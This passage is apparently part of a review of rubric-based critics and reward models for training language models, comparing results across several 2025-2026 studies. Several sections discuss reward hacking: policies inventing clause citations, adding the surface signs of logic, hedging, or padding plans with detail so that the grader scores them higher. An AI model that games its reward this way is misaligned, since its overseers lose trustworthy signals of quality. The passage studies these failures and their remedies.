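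Training and testing can also treat ties differently. LLaVA-Critic-R1's prompt lets the critic call two responses equally good, and some of its training labels are ties, but every pair in VL-RewardBench has a better response. If the test counts a tie as an error, a critic that has learned to answer "tie" when uncertain will score lower than one that guesses. STEP-GRM allows ties on individual criteria but must always pick an overall winner. When Chen and colleagues removed ties on individual criteria, the average score fell from 79.7% to 79.4%.

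A cleaner experiment would train two critics from the same model, with the same labels and rewards, but include written criteria in only one critic's training prompts. Testing both critics with and without the criteria would show whether criteria help a critic learn to judge or only help when they are in the prompt.

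## Does a better-worded critic train a better model?

In the few experiments that varied the criteria, better criteria mostly led to better policies. But a critic's benchmark score doesn't reliably predict how good a policy it will train, and policies can learn to appear to meet a criterion without meeting it.

### Choosing among 128 answers

A critic can improve results without further training if it chooses among finished answers. Wang and colleagues had LLaVA-Critic-R1 answer each question 128 times and then judge its own answers in a knockout tournament. The critic compared the answers in pairs, and only the winners advanced, until one remained after seven rounds. When the critic rated two answers as tied, the program picked one at random.

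| Method of choosing | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | MMMU | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 74.0 | 49.7 | 30.6 | 55.2 | 65.1 |
| Most common answer of 128 | 76.4 | 54.7 | 32.9 | 60.0 | 67.4 |
| Knockout, untrained critic | 77.1 | 55.2 | 34.7 | 61.9 | 67.9 |
| Knockout, LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 78.9 | 60.9 | 44.1 | 66.4 | 69.7 |
| At least one of 128 correct | 94.8 | 87.5 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 93.6 |

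When the trained critic chose among answers by knockout, accuracy on MathVision, a set of maths problems with images, rose from 30.6% to 44.1%. The untrained critic, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 34.7% with the same answers, so training the critic added 9.4 points. This shows that a better critic helps, but the experiment didn't vary the criteria, so it doesn't show whether better wording would help too.

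At least one of the 128 candidate answers was correct for 97.7% of the MathVision questions, but the critic failed to select a correct one on more than half. If only one of the 128 is correct, it has to win seven knockout comparisons in a row, and a critic that judges each comparison correctly 90% of the time would select it only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). The 97.7% also includes lucky guesses, which a critic that checks the reasoning might reasonably reject. Wang and colleagues conclude that the critic is still far from optimal and that the reward benchmarks don't reveal this weakness.

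Those benchmarks did predict which of two versions would choose better among its own answers. LLaVA-Critic-R1+, which started from a stronger reasoning model, averaged 64.9% on the two reward benchmarks, compared with 68.1% for LLaVA-Critic-R1. Across the five tests in the table, LLaVA-Critic-R1+ scored 2.3 points higher on average when each model gave a single answer, but 0.5 points lower when each chose among 128 of its own answers.

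### Why training is a harder test

When a critic provides the reward in training, each update makes the policy more likely to write whatever the critic has just rewarded, including anything it rewarded by mistake. The critic's mistakes don't affect what the policy writes next if it is only used to choose among answers.

Suppose a critic checks lease summaries for groundedness but accepts any sentence that cites a clause number. It judges 95% of ordinary pairs correctly, but is always wrong when the worse summary contains invented clause numbers. If 2% of the pairs in a benchmark contain such a summary, the critic's accuracy is 93%. A policy trained on its verdicts could soon learn to invent clause numbers. Once half of the pairs contain such a summary, the critic's accuracy falls below 50%.

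Other criteria have similar weaknesses. A policy can appear logical by numbering its steps and writing "therefore" between them, or avoid falsehoods by hedging every claim until it says almost nothing. Naming a criterion tells the critic what to look for, but the policy may learn to produce only the outward signs of it.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes how a rubric reward relates to the simpler rewards used for maths and code. A rubric reward combines several weighted criteria. If there is only one criterion, with a weight of 1, and it checks the response against a known answer, the formula reduces to

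reward = match(known answer, policy's answer)

where a match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. A program can check this, so persuasive writing won't help the policy. Once a criterion needs a model's judgement, the policy can gain by misleading that model.

### When the less accurate reward trains the better policy

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, compared several rewards while keeping the policy, requests and training budget the same. They combined up to three scores, each between 0 and 1:

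- **Rubric.** Before training, GPT-5 wrote weighted criteria for each request without seeing any responses. During training, Qwen3.5-35B judged whether a response met each criterion fully, partly or not at all, which earned 1, 0.5 or 0.
- **Overall.** The same judge gave the response a mark out of 10, without a rubric.
- **Code.** Small programs checked explicit requirements, such as word limits and required phrases.

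For requests with requirements that a program can check, the full reward is

reward = (rubric + code + α × overall) / (2 + α)

The weight α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 training steps. Weng and colleagues reason that responses to a request become more alike in overall quality as training goes on, so specific requirements become more useful for telling them apart.

In the lease example, suppose one summary scores 0.9 on the rubric and 0.8 overall but breaks the 100-word limit, while another scores 0.7 on both and stays within the limit. At the start of training, the long summary scores higher without the code score, 0.85 to 0.70, but the short one scores higher with it, 0.80 to 0.57.

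Weng and colleagues used each reward to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They also trained a policy with Skywork, a scalar reward model:

| Reward | Reward's accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Policy's IFEval score | Policy's WritingBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | – | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork | 84.1 | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall only | 80.0 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 77.0 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
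| Rubric and overall | 84.7 | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall and code | 85.1 | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Skywork was 7.1 points more accurate than the rubric on RewardBench 2, but it trained a worse policy. The Skywork policy averaged 44.2 across IFEval, WritingBench and IFBench (another test of instruction following), compared with 47.2 for the rubric policy. The gap came from instruction following, even though Skywork also scored higher on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests judges on precise instructions, with 66.2% compared with 54.4% for the rubric. A developer who chose between them using only that part of the benchmark would still have picked the reward that trained the worse policy.

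The overall mark was also more accurate than the rubric on RewardBench 2, but the policy trained with it scored 4.7 points lower on WritingBench and about the same on IFEval. Written criteria therefore seem to have helped the policy in a way that RewardBench 2 accuracy did not reflect. However, GPT-5 wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1 scored the WritingBench responses, so part of the gain may reflect preferences that OpenAI's models share.

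Adding the code score raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by only 0.4 points but raised the policy's IFEval score by 3.5. Some of the IFEval gain is unsurprising, because IFEval tests the kind of requirement that the programs check. The programs also made the reward steadier. Weng and colleagues took 100 requests, each with 16 responses that differed in how many checkable requirements they met, and scored each response ten times. The top-ranked response met all the checkable requirements 69.5% of the time with the code score and 48.0% without it.

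A response's advantage changed sign between repeated scorings 18.6% of the time without the code score and 11.8% of the time with it. When this happens in training, whether the policy learns to repeat or avoid a response depends on chance. Standard GRPO can amplify this noise because it divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Weng and colleagues left out the division, and the policy improved faster in a trial run.

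### The same criteria for every response

A critic that writes its criteria after reading a response may judge one lease summary mainly on clarity and the next on completeness. GRPO would then directly compare marks that measure different things. To avoid this, Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, trained a 4-billion-parameter critic called CE-RM-4B. It writes criteria from the request alone, then uses them to mark every response from 0 to 10 in half-point steps.

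The critic can also adjust a mark for something its criteria left out. This may matter a lot, because self-written rubrics lowered accuracy in Sun and colleagues' experiment, where the prompt prohibited additions.

Hu and colleagues used CE-RM-4B to train Qwen3-8B for 250 steps. For comparison, they trained the same policy with a critic that wrote new criteria for each response, and with CompassJudger1-32B, a larger existing judge. The scores below come from two versions of Arena-Hard:

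| Critic | Responses per group | Arena-Hard v0.1 | v2, hard prompts | v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | – | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger1-32B | 4 | 75.0 | 13.4 | 27.1 |
| New criteria for each response | 4 | 71.0 | 12.9 | 37.6 |
| CE-RM-4B | 4 | 75.7 | 16.3 | 42.9 |
| CE-RM-4B, average of four marks | 4 | 78.3 | 17.6 | 48.0 |
| CompassJudger1-32B | 8 | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
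| New criteria for each response | 8 | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM-4B | 8 | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

Using the same criteria for every response improved the policy's scores by 3.4 to 5.3 points with groups of four responses and by 4.7 to 9.2 points with groups of eight. This fits the explanation, because a larger group has more responses that inconsistent criteria could put in the wrong order. Qwen3-Max, an untrained judge, showed a similar pattern. Writing the criteria before reading the responses, instead of afterwards, raised its accuracy by 0.3 points on a test with two responses per request, 1.0 on one with four and 1.5 on one with six. Those tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so the number of responses may not be the only cause of the larger gains.

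Average benchmark scores also gave little indication of where the better critic would help when CompassJudger was compared with CE-RM-4B. CompassJudger averaged 56.5% on five reward benchmarks, and CE-RM-4B averaged 77.4%. With groups of four, the policies trained with the two critics scored within a point of each other on Arena-Hard v0.1 but 15.8 points apart on creative writing.

Averaging four marks improved creative writing by another 5.1 points, about as much as using the same criteria had. Hu and colleagues used language models to judge the trained policies, so these gains could partly reflect features that such judges score higher than people would. The Arena-Hard scores are adjusted for style, which should reduce this problem.

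### Specific requirements and general guidelines

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained policies to write research plans, using both instance-specific and generic criteria. A model read published papers and extracted a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan from each. Because it saw the whole paper, it could include requirements that a model reading only the goal might miss. Machine-learning experts later rated 84% of these requirements as necessary.

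The grader was a fixed copy of the initial model and, unlike the policy, was given the requirements. For each requirement, it checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines on matters such as detail, overlooked flaws and cost. A requirement counted as satisfied only if that part of the plan violated none of them.

To see what each kind of criterion contributed, Goel and colleagues trained a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, with a 30-billion-parameter grader. Claude Sonnet 4 then assessed the plans:

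| Criteria used in training | Requirements satisfied |
|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 12.0% |
| Specific requirements only | 19.8% |
| General guidelines only | 20.9% |
| Both | 29.7% |

The requirements and the guidelines worked about equally well alone, and using both added about nine points. That makes sense, because the requirements specify what a plan must cover and the guidelines help the grader check whether it does so properly. But Claude also used both to assess the plans, so the policy trained with both was tested on the criteria it was trained on. The advantage might be smaller if the plans were judged by different criteria.

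Human experts confirmed that the full method helped. Twenty-five of them compared plans from a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way with plans from its initial version, and preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% of their judgements. A panel of three leading models made the same comparisons, and its agreement with the experts was well above chance but modest (κ = 0.297). The experts didn't assess policies trained with only one kind of criterion, and because the agreement was modest, the automatic results can't fully replace that assessment.

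### Meeting the criteria only in appearance

The experts preferred the trained model's plans 77.1% of the time for meeting the stated requirements and 72.5% for soundness, but only 43.7% for clarity of execution and 36.4% for feasibility, which included avoiding unnecessary steps.

The seven guidelines already included cost and effort, but the grader applied this criterion poorly. It rated the plans as more efficient as training went on, while Claude rated them as less efficient. Their overall scores also began to diverge after about 120 steps. The grader's scores kept rising, and superfluous details in the later plans may have misled it.

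The strictness of the grading probably contributed. The experts usually passed a requirement if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. They passed 79.8% of the requirements for the trained model and 73.8% for the initial one. The grader's instructions were stricter, since one violated guideline was enough to fail a requirement.

Strictness can make a reward more informative, because a lenient grader may give every plan full marks, while a stricter one can distinguish a workable method from a vague mention of a requirement. The danger is that strictness also affects which changes earn the policy more reward. Lack of specific detail was the most common violation at first, so the policy could easily earn more reward by adding detail, and it kept doing so after Claude had stopped seeing any benefit.

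Goel and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Limiting length.** Early versions of the policy wrote much longer plans, which could cover more requirements. The researchers limited the final plan to 750 words and subtracted a full point for breaking the limit, as much as a perfect rubric score was worth. This controlled length, but the experts still found the plans too complicated.
- **Listing weaknesses first.** Smaller graders passed too many requirements. Asking for the plan's weaknesses before the marks made the grader stricter and brought it closer to Claude's assessments.
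- **Stopping early.** The researchers used Claude's marks to choose the version from step 100, before the scores diverged. A developer training the most capable model available would have no stronger judge to use, and would need human experts instead.
- **Keeping the policy close to its starting point.** A common safeguard, the KL penalty, lowers the reward as the policy's outputs become less like the initial model's. In the smaller policy, it reduced the share of satisfied requirements from 29.7% to 23.3%, so the researchers left it out. They looked through the plans and found no obvious exploitation without it.

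Another remedy is to use exact checks wherever possible, as Weng and colleagues did with code. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that combining known answers for closed questions with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than either reward alone. It also describes using rubrics in mathematics, where they can penalise spurious steps that a check of the final answer would miss.

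### Rewarding a critic for useful advice

A critic can also exploit the criteria used to train it. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, the critic writes advice that the policy, Qwen3-8B, uses to revise a response. The critic was trained with one of three rewards, all scored by gpt-oss-120B. The first measures whether the advice looks sound, and the second measures whether the revised response is better. The third, TAISCORE, combines whether the advice identified a real weakness, whether the policy followed it and whether that aspect of the response improved.

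The researchers then trained the policy with DPO to prefer its improved revisions to its original responses. They compared the three rewards with advice from an untrained and much larger critic:

| Source of the advice | WritingBench | Creative tasks in HelloBench | Quality of research reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 72.33 | 39.14 | 81.89 |
| Untrained 120-billion-parameter critic | 75.41 | 50.93 | 82.51 |
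| Critic rewarded for sound-looking advice | 75.18 | 49.75 | 82.32 |
| Critic rewarded for better revisions | 75.63 | 45.14 | 82.38 |
| Critic rewarded with TAISCORE | 75.96 | 53.78 | 82.63 |
| TAISCORE, with repeated retraining | 76.72 | 54.62 | 83.15 |

On all three measures, rewarding the critic for sound-looking advice produced a worse policy than using the untrained critic. Advice can be valid and specific yet too hard for the policy to follow. Rewarding the critic for better revisions has a different weakness, because the policy can improve a response while ignoring the advice. A second attempt without advice raised the WritingBench score by 0.97 points. TAISCORE's advice raised it by 2.78 points, but by only 0.55 when the researchers gave the policy advice meant for a different response.

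TAISCORE's lead over the other two rewards on WritingBench was less than a point. In a small human check, three students compared responses to 50 requests and, by majority vote, preferred the TAISCORE policy to the one trained with the untrained critic's advice by 35 to 7, with 7 ties. The students didn't compare the three rewards, so the only evidence that the choice of criteria mattered comes from automatic scores.

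Alternating between training the critic and training the policy over three rounds gave the best results. A retrained critic can adapt, whereas a fixed one may keep pointing out weaknesses that the policy has already overcome. The students preferred the alternating version to ordinary TAISCORE by 36 to 5, with 8 ties. But the judge that calculates TAISCORE stayed the same throughout, so the critic and policy could still learn together to exploit its mistakes.
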